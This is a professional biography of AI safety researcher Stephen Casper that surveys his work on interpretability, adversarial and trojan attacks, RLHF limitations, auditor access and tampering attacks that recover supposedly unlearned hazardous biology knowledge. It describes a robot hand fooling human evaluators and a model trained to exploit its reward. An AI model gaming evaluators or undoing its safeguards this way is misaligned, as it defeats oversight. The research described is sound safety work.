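# Stephen Casper: a professional biography

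## How did Casper come to AI safety research at Harvard?

Stephen Casper, who goes by Cas, is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. He studies how AI systems fail, how to build safeguards that hold up under attack, and how governments might oversee the companies that make these systems. He earned a bachelor's degree in statistics from Harvard College in 2021 and that September began a doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. He finished in 2026 with a thesis on testing and protecting AI models by tampering with their internal workings, and became an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School the same year. Before joining the faculty, according to the school, he did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that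 tests advanced models.

Casper's undergraduate work was scattered across several topics. Between 2018 and 2021, Casper rebuilt a teaching programme for a student club, helped measure redundancy in oversized neural networks, looked for hidden structure in their connections, wrote a paper on decision theory, and trained game-playing programs to beat others.

### Some terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a value called its activation. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The weights hold what the network has learned and stay fixed after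 training, while the activations change with each input.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs, which people may not understand even when the network works well. An adversarial attack is an input, opponent or modification designed to make an AI system fail. The textbook example is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an agent acts in an environment, often a video game, and adjusts its policy (its way of choosing actions) to collect more rewards.

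### From biotechnology to AI

In the summer of 2018, Casper worked on a bioinformatics project in George Church's genetics laboratory at Harvard Medical School. That year he also read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which argues that a machine far more capable than people could escape their control, and that people need to solve this problem before such a machine exists. Casper told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he had become convinced AI offered a better opportunity than biotechnology to improve the world. "I pretty quickly cast all my plans aside," he said.

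Comparing whole fields by how much good a person could do in them is characteristic of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to help others most. Casper sat on the board of Harvard College's effective altruism club. In *Stephen M. Casper*, a December 2020 profile for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, Abugov credited him with founding and chairing the club's Arete Fellowship and designing its curriculum. However, the club had already run a fellowship of some kind since about 2012. By 2018 the fellowship had little organisation and no good set of materials. The board made Casper its chair that summer, and he renamed it and wrote new materials from scratch.

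Arete was a nine-week programme, something between a reading group and a seminar. Newcomers did about an hour's reading a week and met for an hour's discussion, usually over dinner. By Casper's count, 43 of the 45 students who started in the first year finished, and about half stayed involved with the club. He also wrote a handover guide so that other universities could copy the programme, and according to Abugov, more than 25 groups had done so by late 2020. At Brown University, Nick Whitaker and Emma Abele built a semester-long accredited course on the curriculum. The fellowship continued after Casper left Harvard. When Scott and Wall-Feng visited a session in 2023 for *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, their article in the *Crimson*, it was still the usual way into the club. It had been cut to seven weeks, and roughly 40 students had taken part the previous autumn.

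The Future of Life Institute's profile *Stephen Casper*, from his time at MIT, still describes him as an effective altruist, though he has since moved some distance from the movement. He was clearly part of it as a student, when he told Abugov that he meant to work on preventing an AI apocalypse, a cause he was "totally into, but not in a creepy death cult way".

### What the extra units do

Casper learned to do research in the laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, which studies vision in brains and machines at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School. The first paper from that work, *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021, was a study of what the additional units do when a network is made wider, with more units in each layer. Widening a network tends to leave its accuracy on new data the same or better, even though a network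 with far more adjustable weights than training examples could be expected to memorise the examples and do badly on new ones.

The team trained several standard designs of image classifier at widths from a quarter of the usual size to four times it, along with some small networks on artificial data, and counted two kinds of dispensable unit. Prunable units can be switched off without changing the output much. The researchers estimated their number by switching off units at random until a fifth of the network's answers on test data changed. Redundant units have activations that are a weighted sum of those of other units in the same layer. To count them, the researchers calculated how many independent patterns of activity accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer, and treated the units beyond that number as redundant.

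A unit can be redundant without being safe to remove. For example, a unit that feeds the output with weight 2 can be replaced by two identical copies whose weights add up to 2. The output stays the same, and one copy is redundant. If the weights are 2 and 0, the copy with weight 0 can be removed. If they are 51 and −49, switching off either copy changes the output drastically.

Doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units in nearly every experiment. The exceptions were redundancy in the Inception-v3 design and prunability in one set of networks trained on random labels. Much of the added width therefore went into units that a narrower network could have done without. Whether prunable or redundant units appeared depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. In one family of networks, changing how widely those weights varied increased one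 kind of unit and reduced the other. Standard techniques for discouraging memorisation made only a modest difference.

The growth in dispensable units cannot by itself explain why large networks do well on new data, because these units also multiplied when the team gave the training images random labels, which the networks could only memorize. The number of useful units rose with width too, but more slowly. The team suspected that the extra units might make wide networks harder to interpret, but when it compared images generated to excite individual units, the differences between narrow and wide networks had no consistent direction.

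### Clusters in the weights

Casper's work on dispensable units examined networks one unit or one layer at a time, while his other undergraduate project looked for larger parts. He collaborated on it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, particularly with Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Engineers understand a complicated machine by understanding its modules and how they fit together. If trained networks were also made up of modules, people might understand them the same way.

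Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, began by drawing the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose thickness is the size of its weight, ignoring whether the weight is positive or negative. They then divided the points into groups and scored the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = the sum, over all groups, of (weight leaving the group ÷ total weight attached to the group)

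A low score means that strong connections mostly stay inside groups. Suppose there are four neurons, with connections of weight 8 for A–B and C–D, and weight 1 for A–C and B–D. The weights at each neuron add up to 9, so the total for any pair is 18. Grouping the neurons as {A,B} and {C,D} cuts only the two weak connections, for a score of 2/18 + 2/18 = 0.22. Grouping them as {A,C} and {B,D} cuts the two strong connections instead, for a score of 16/18 + 16/18 = 1.78.

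Thousands of neurons can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so the researchers used a standard shortcut called spectral clustering. It turns the graph into a matrix, uses the matrix's eigenvectors to give each neuron a position, and groups neurons that are close together. The researchers usually divided the neurons into 12 groups.

Any network with uneven weights will show some clustering, so a low score means little on its own. The team therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, keeping the same numbers but changing their arrangement, and scored the shuffled copies for comparison. In one set of runs with ten groups, simple networks trained to read handwritten digits scored 7.14 on average, against 7.40 for their shuffled copies. With dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, the scores were 6.69 and 7.42. The team had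 pruned these networks, deleting nine-tenths of their weights. Each of the 20 networks scored lower than all 320 of its shuffled copies.

The result is statistically clear, but the structure it describes is rather loose. Dividing an n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. That share was about 67% for the dropout networks, compared with 74% when the weights were arranged at random. Training had moved some weight inside the groups, but most of the weight still ran between them.

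The effect did not appear in every network. Six well-known networks trained by others on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were all more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. Mid-sized networks trained on a smaller image collection, CIFAR-10, usually were not, unless the team combined dropout with pruning, and few practitioners prune their networks. When the team divided the digit-reading networks into two groups instead of ten or twelve, it found no significant clustering. Every network in the study classified images, apart from a few that the team trained on artificial tasks.

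In one experiment on where the clusters come from, Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in a single image. In one version the digits matched and the network had to name them. In the other they were independent, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task favors handling the two halves separately before combining them, and networks trained on it were more clusterable, relative to their shuffles, than those trained on the first. The team also tried building in clusters by strengthening connections within randomly chosen groups before training. This worked in simple networks without reducing test accuracy, but had much less effect in convolutional networks, the kind generally used for images at the time.

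### Do the groups do different jobs?

These divisions are all based on how neurons are connected. Two groups with few connections between them may still do much the same thing, or do nothing that a person could describe, and the divisions would then be of little use for interpretability. Casper and the CHAI group took up this problem in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, which they posted in October 2021 and revised under a new title the following February. In the revision, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) borrowed two methods that researchers had mostly used on single neurons.

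In the first test, called a lesion after the term from brain science, the researchers switched off a whole group of neurons and measured how far accuracy fell, overall and for each class of image. In the second, they used an algorithm to generate an image that excited the group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all of a group's neurons at once, the neurons probably respond to related features. In both tests, they compared the group with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They formed the groups either from the weights alone or from which neurons tended to be active together.

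In every network they lesioned, switching off groups did unusual damage more often than chance would predict, but this result concerned only the most important groups. The average group mattered more than a random set of neurons in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, but less in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10. The generated images gave more consistent evidence. In the large VGG networks, groups responded to their best image some 10 to 20% more strongly than random sets did. However, the groups did not correspond to classes. There was no "dog" group, for example, whose loss hurt only the recognition of dogs, and by that measure the groups were often less specialised than random sets.

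Perhaps the most surprising result is that groups found from the weights alone did about as well as groups found by watching the network run. The paper acknowledges that its methods can identify groups worth a closer look but not what those groups do, and that its two measures are only stand-ins for the kind of specialisation a person could understand.

Other studies strengthen the objection. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested networks made of two equal halves, varying the number of connections between them. The halves specialised only when the separation was extreme. A network could score 0.35 for structural modularity, out of a maximum of 0.5, with little or no specialisation. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on the CHAI work, found that clustering neurons by their weights did not help with modularity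 across clusters. Given these results, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a workshop paper Casper led from MIT, overstates the case when it calls image networks "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", and "detectably" would fit the numbers better than "highly".

### Agents that make other agents fail

In the same period, Casper wrote a solo paper on decision theory, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020). It argues that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting flaw in how it makes choices, harmless in ordinary use but ruinous when an opponent exploits it. In one example, a player chooses between two boxes after a reliable predictor has put three dollars in the box it expects the player to leave and a one-dollar loss in the other. An agent that considers only what its choices cause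 will keep playing and losing forever.

For his senior thesis, Casper turned to opponents that a student could train. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at Berkeley (2019) had already trained a simulated humanoid robot to exploit a fixed, well-trained rival in two-player contests. The attacker won reliably, though its movements looked random and uncoordinated. Further training could protect the victim against that attacker, but the same method then produced a new attacker that beat the retrained victim.

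Attackers of this kind had black-box access: they could play against the victim but could not inspect its internals. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper gave them white-box access, so they could also observe the victim's network during the game. In an October 2022 note for Effective Thesis, an organisation that advises students on research topics, he described this as making one AI system "wreak havoc on another" with the help of mind-reading. He told Effective Thesis in an interview that he had persisted for a long time with experiments for the project that were not working, and he advised other students to begin with the simplest experiment possible. One failed idea was to have the attacker learn its own model of the victim from the outside, which would have made white-box access unnecessary.

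The thesis led to a paper with the same title as the note, which Casper finished at MIT with Kreiman, Hadfield-Menell and Taylor Killian and posted in September 2022. In a later version, retitled *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), they trained 20 agents to play a simulated football game, each controlling a team of eleven, and then trained attackers against them. Black-box attackers saw only the pitch. White-box attackers also saw the victim's probabilities for its next move and its estimate of how well it was doing, or the activations in the last layer of its network, or all of these. Every white-box attacker outperformed the black-box one. Those that could see the activations did as well after 5 million steps of training as the black-box attacker did after 50 million.

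White-box attackers need access to a system's internals, which most real attackers lack. Casper and colleagues argue that methods requiring this access favour people looking for faults in order to fix them, because a system's developers nearly always have it and outsiders usually do not. That holds as long as the developers keep the weights private. It also leaves open whether finding the faults makes them easier to repair. Casper reported in a 2022 note that training against white-box attackers made victims more robust, but the retitled paper does not list this among its contributions. It lists the stronger attacks, which the team also tried on GPT-2, a small language model, by training an attacker to alter the model's activations until it produced toxic text.

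The thesis, *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, won a Thomas Temple Hoopes Prize, which Harvard gives for excellent undergraduate work. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *2020–2021 Student Prize Recipients* (2021) lists a $5,000 award and names Kreiman as the supervisor who nominated the thesis.

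## What did Casper work on in the first years at MIT, and with whom?

At MIT, Casper joined the Algorithmic Alignment Group, run by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on how to give AI systems goals that match what people want. The goals that designers write down usually leave something out. In 2020, Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved that, under mild conditions, a system that pursues such a goal will by default exploit the gap between the written goal and the intended one. The group's papers from 2022 and 2023 also deal with copyright, recommendation systems, and contracts between AI agents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported Casper through its Vitalik Buterin Fellowship for doctoral students working on AI safety.

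In his second year, Casper told Effective Thesis that his current projects all involved "attacking networks and interpreting them by attacking them". Attacks can test explanations of neural networks, many of which sound plausible but are never tested. For example, a researcher who believes that a network associates some visual feature with flies can add that feature to a picture of something else and check whether the network classifies the picture as a fly.

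### Attacks that a person can describe

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) set out to build adversarial attacks from things people can recognise. Ordinary attacks make faint pixel changes that usually look like noise, so they show that a network can fail but give people little idea why. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022.

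The team used an image generator, a network that turns numbers into realistic pictures. Changing the activations partway through a generator alters the shapes, colours and textures in the finished picture. An algorithm adjusted those activations to produce a small square patch, pasted the patch into photographs, and went on adjusting until the classifier gave the photographs a wrong label that the researchers had chosen. In outline, it minimised:

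loss = (classifier's distance from the chosen wrong label) + (penalty for a noisy or undisguised patch)

A disguised patch looks like something other than the target class. Each patch covered a sixteenth of the photograph, and the algorithm kept changing the photograph and the patch's position, colour and angle, so a patch had to work almost anywhere. For comparison, the team also pasted in small photographs of the target class. With these, the classifier's average confidence in the target class was only 0.24%.

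Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls. The researchers guessed that any similar object would have the same effect, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's confidence that the picture showed a bee had been 55%, and it was now 97% confident that it showed a fly. Similarly, adding a blue object could make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one. The attacks also revealed a link between bikinis and a particular type of skin, though the researchers acknowledged that older methods could find such associations with a single class. The new capability was finding features that cause errors only in combination with something else, as the traffic light did with the bee.

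The patches also worked when printed. The team printed ten of its strongest and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, including a banana and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was 31%, so the patches kept more than half of their effect, though results varied widely between photographs.

These experiments show that such weaknesses exist, but not how common they are. The researchers picked the suspicious features by eye, allowed themselves up to ten pasted images for most of the attacks, and displayed the six most affected photographs out of 50. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search. Their program makes artificial patches, looks for natural photographs that produce similar activations in the target network, and keeps the photographs that best fool the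 network. It found hundreds of weaknesses that people could easily describe. The paper won best paper at that year's NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety.

### A test with planted faults

None of this showed whether people learn more from attacks than from other interpretability tools. The comparison is difficult with real faults because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted the faults themselves. They put 12 trojans into an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong answer. They planted each one by mislabelling a small share of the training images, about one in 3,000 for most trojans.

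Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a clownfish that made the network label the image "albatross". Another four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of elephant skin. The last four were objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network label the picture "cicada". The pasted pictures and the styles worked at least 82% of the time, and the objects worked 31 to 43% of the time.

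The team first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. The researchers gave these tools a large advantage by using images that already contained the trigger, but most still struggled to beat a simple program that only marks edges.

Feature synthesis is harder because the tools have to create pictures of a possible trigger without an example. The team tested seven existing tools and two of its own on 1,000 people, in groups of 100. Each group saw the pictures from one tool, or from all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. People using the best single tool were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Those who saw the pictures from all nine tools did slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool helped people find the style triggers.

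The leading tools were all based on Casper's own feature-level attacks. That may be because the attacks are good, but the task also suits them, since a trojan is very similar to what adversarial attacks are designed to find. Casper and the team caution that real faults are probably harder to find than planted triggers, which tend to be unusually strong, and that a tool that fails this test may still be valuable for something else.

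Other researchers have since improved on the 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network, in which Jieun Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of one of Casper's tools. Five entries also tried to guess four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two identified all four, one of them with a quite different method that tests the network's sensitivity to words. The style triggers remained unsolved. Researchers have also planted faults in language models and then searched for them. At Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in its own reward system and had teams investigate it without telling them what was wrong.

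### Should interpretability have to be useful?

In February 2023 Casper applied the same standard to the whole field in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve forum posts. He argued that interpretability research was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", a line he admitted was meant to provoke. Engineers working on real systems hardly used its tools. He wanted researchers to judge a tool by whether it helps someone predict how a network will handle new inputs, change the network's behaviour, or replace the network with something simpler. He thought a sophisticated method should get no extra credit if looking through test examples works just as well.

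His criticism focused on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step computations inside a network. Casper thought that papers in this area relied too much on hand-picked examples and studied toy problems for which a person could easily guess the mechanism, whereas people use neural networks for problems they cannot solve with a simple program. He also thought the work was unlikely to scale because it took so much expert labour. He concluded that the only mechanistic work AI safety researchers should prioritise was automating the search for explanations.

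He also accused the field of isolating itself by giving new names to old problems. When a commenter defended new framings as productive, Casper replied that in this case they had caused confusion and "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

Some researchers replied that he was asking for tools too early. Networks seem to store many features in overlapping patterns of activity, and people may not be able to take apart a large model at all until they understand that overlap. Work on small models would then be a necessary first step, even if no engineer has a use for it. Even the sceptical side in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, accepted that methods that are far from useful can become useful as they gradually grow more powerful. The potential benefit is also large. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might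 let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's restrictions.

I think this reply defends exploratory work well, but Casper never opposed such work. He objected that it took up most of the field's effort and that researchers presented it as if it already made anyone safer. Those objections are harder to answer by appealing to future benefits.

Since then, some of the field's leading researchers have moved towards his position. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Late that year his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems with measurable results. The team now recommends trying the simplest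 methods first, which is very close to what Casper had asked for. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited work at Anthropic in which a simple way of adjusting a model's activations had beaten more complex ones.

Casper's own forecasts were less successful. By 2024 he had become more hopeful about sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into simpler features. A prediction market gave them a 63% chance of beating other methods at a practical task within a year, which he thought was too low. According to *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, practical uses of such descriptions of a model's internals generally did not outperform simpler methods, although the field has begun to feel exciting again.

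The disagreement in 2026 is mostly about how much purely exploratory work to fund. According to one reply to the DeepMind team, which gives Newton and Darwin as examples, nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting, which would at least address Casper's complaint about expert labour. The two sides also work together. Casper co-wrote the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others, including Nanda and several researchers from Anthropic.

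### What can go wrong with human feedback

By 2023 Casper was working on language models as well as image classifiers. The most widely used method for making these models helpful and safe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. It has three steps:

1. **Collect feedback.** People compare outputs from the model, usually two answers at a time, and choose the better one.
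2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)). With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%.
3. **Train the policy.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well.

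In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues sorted the problems with RLHF by the step at which they arise, with a separate group for the difficulties of training the reward model and the policy together. They also distinguished tractable problems, which better RLHF could fix, from fundamental ones, which could be overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF.

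In one experiment, people watching flat images were supposed to reward a robot hand for grasping an object. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same to them. This problem is tractable, since better information would help the evaluators. In another experiment, people checking a model's summaries had the full text and unlimited time but still missed more than half of the critical errors. Casper and Davies's team consider the difficulty of judging hard tasks a fundamental problem, and expect it to get worse as models surpass the people who grade them.

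A choice between two answers also doesn't show how much better one is. Suppose people always value answer A at 1, but value answer B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training will favour A.

The survey lists 23 problems, of which 10 are fundamental. Four of the fundamental problems concern the reward model, which has only one tractable problem. One of the four is that a single score cannot represent people who disagree. In the studies the survey cites, evaluators agreed with each other or with researchers only 63 to 77% of the time.

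The word "fundamental" can mislead because it depends on how RLHF is defined. Developers can replace the human evaluators with an AI model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats as an alternative to RLHF and reports as successful for language models. By Casper and Davies's definition, this would count as leaving RLHF behind, but a model can exploit an imperfect score whether people or machines supplied the feedback, so the problem would remain. Casper and Davies's survey recommends combining several safeguards that fail in different ways, and having companies disclose how they use RLHF so that outsiders can check.

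### Surveys, large teams and mentoring

The RLHF survey had 32 authors, from universities, a research company and a non-profit. Casper had already helped lead a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks, with Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022). *Toward Transparent AI* connected interpretability to related subjects such as adversarial attacks, network compression and modularity, an earlier interest of his. He told Effective Thesis that writing a survey had taught him more than anything else he had done, and that he had never had a particularly good research idea without reading deeply first. He advised students to read perhaps 50 papers on a topic and write up what was missing.

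Casper has also mentored junior researchers through MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors, and through ERA and GovAI, which run research fellowships on AI risk and AI governance. His current MATS group is based in Boston and works like an academic collaboration. According to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, he looks for people who have research experience, have led projects, show good judgement about what to work on, think critically about impact and are interested in academia. He also wants evidence that they can "succeed even when not set up to succeed".

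Several of his mentees have been first authors on papers with him. In 2024, Aengus Lynch led a study of how to test whether a language model has really forgotten something, and Abhay Sheshadri led one on training models to resist attacks on their activations. Zora Che led the 2025 paper *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

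## Why did Casper turn to tampering with models, and what did the experiments find?

People usually test whether an AI model can do something dangerous by asking it to and reading the answer. A harmful answer shows that the model has the ability, but a refusal or a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because another wording might have worked and nobody can try them all. Language models process text as word fragments called tokens, and there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

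From 2024, Casper worked on this problem by changing the model as well as the prompt. A model tampering attack alters a model's weights or activations, which can bring out abilities that no tester has elicited with a prompt. Tampering became the subject of his doctoral thesis.

### What should auditors be able to see?

Governments were beginning to rely on outside audits of AI systems, but as far as the public knew, auditors of the leading models had only ever had black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that thorough audits also need white-box access and what they called outside-the-box access, meaning training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

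With white-box access, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input will push a model towards failure. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. An auditor can also fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new examples) to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back.

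The team also hoped that a model's internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, to show that a model doesn't pander to users' politics, an auditor limited to black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Showing that the model's activations do not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence. This is the weakest part of the team's case because, unlike the arguments from attacks and fine-tuning, it depends on interpretability tools of the kind Casper had criticised a year earlier. The team concedes that these tools are imperfect.

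Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or even the model itself, which criminals might then misuse. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites, and the law could bind them to secrecy, as it does financial auditors. Companies already trust their own employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire them away.

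The interface is the least developed of these ideas. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from some quantities that look harmless, and the team says that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem. On-site work avoids most of this difficulty but costs more.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because such access carries fewer risks and shows how a system behaves in use, and leaves open when auditors need more. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Casper's team wanted access to increase with the scrutiny required, and wanted auditors to disclose their level of access so that nobody would mistake a light check for a thorough one.

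### Training a model while disturbing it

Developers have a similar problem when they repair a model. In adversarial training, they find inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them, but this often fixes only failures like the ones they found. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) disturbed the network's internal activations instead of its input. Other researchers had already used this against standard attacks on image classifiers, but Casper's team wanted to know whether the technique could also protect a model from failures that nobody had identified.

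If f is the early part of the network, g is the rest, x is an input and y is the right answer, the two methods differ only in where they add the disturbance δ:

adversarial training: choose weights to minimise the worst-case error of g(f(x + δ)) against y

latent adversarial training: choose weights to minimise the worst-case error of g(f(x) + δ) against y

In both, an algorithm searches for the δ that does the most damage within a size limit, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer anyway. Activations deep in a network represent more abstract things than pixels or words do. A small change to them might cause a failure even if nobody knows which input would trigger it.

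The clearest result came from an image classifier in which the team had planted eight trojans. They trained it further on clean images, then tested it against the trojans and 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent adversarial training produced the best network at every trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness.

The benefits for language were smaller and less reliable. In a text classifier, the gain was about 1% on the team's summary measure. In one of two experiments with the chatbot Llama 2, ordinary adversarial training removed trojans better than latent adversarial training did, and some settings of either method entrenched them. The results also depended on which layer the team disturbed. Sheshadri's follow-up, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), used more specific disturbances that push the model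 towards a particular harmful reply, while training teaches it to give a harmless one.

### Tampering as a test

By this time many researchers were working on machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. They usually tested whether the knowledge was gone by asking the model questions. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues instead tested this by tampering with the model.

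They started with one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and used eight methods to make it unlearn biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method, at different points in training, and added one model that other researchers had released, making 65 models. To measure how much of the knowledge remained, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless topics. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

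A method can also score well by ruining the model, so the team subtracted any loss of general ability:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − chance)

Representation rerouting, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, cut accuracy from 70% to 26% but lowered general ability by only about one point. Its score was (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

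The team then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six were tampering attacks. Of those six, two disturbed activations, one deleted some of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one of them on ordinary encyclopedia text. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each method.

| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
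|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
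| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PullBack and project | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Tampering restored most of the accuracy that these methods had removed, even though several of them look excellent when tested only with prompts. The one exception was tamper attack resistance, which had left the model barely able to write fluently. Casper's own technique, latent adversarial training, did not help here, as random misdirection resisted tampering slightly better without it.

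Fine-tuning also reversed unlearning quickly. Each attack used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Every method that had kept the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection. For six of the eight, a single step reversed more than 25 points. A model could hardly learn a field of biology from so little training, so most of the knowledge had probably remained in it.

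Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could reveal a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody had invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack, kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Milder kinds of tampering were better at showing which models were more vulnerable to prompt attacks, though the relationship was weaker for the secret attack. When the team used four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

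The team compares this to designing a building for several times its expected load. The comparison works well for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, but is less convincing for closed ones. No prompt got representation rerouting above 28%, and a regulator who looked only at the 66% would reject a safeguard that might be adequate for a model whose weights stay private. A modest gain in prediction doesn't settle how much weight to give the harsher test. All 65 models also came from the same original, and in a parallel experiment on jailbreaks with nine models, the team found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

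### Leaving the knowledge out

If unlearning only hides knowledge in a model, developers could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Casper led the attacks and the comparison with older safeguards.

The researchers filtered the text before pretraining, the main stage of training. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about one document in twelve. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

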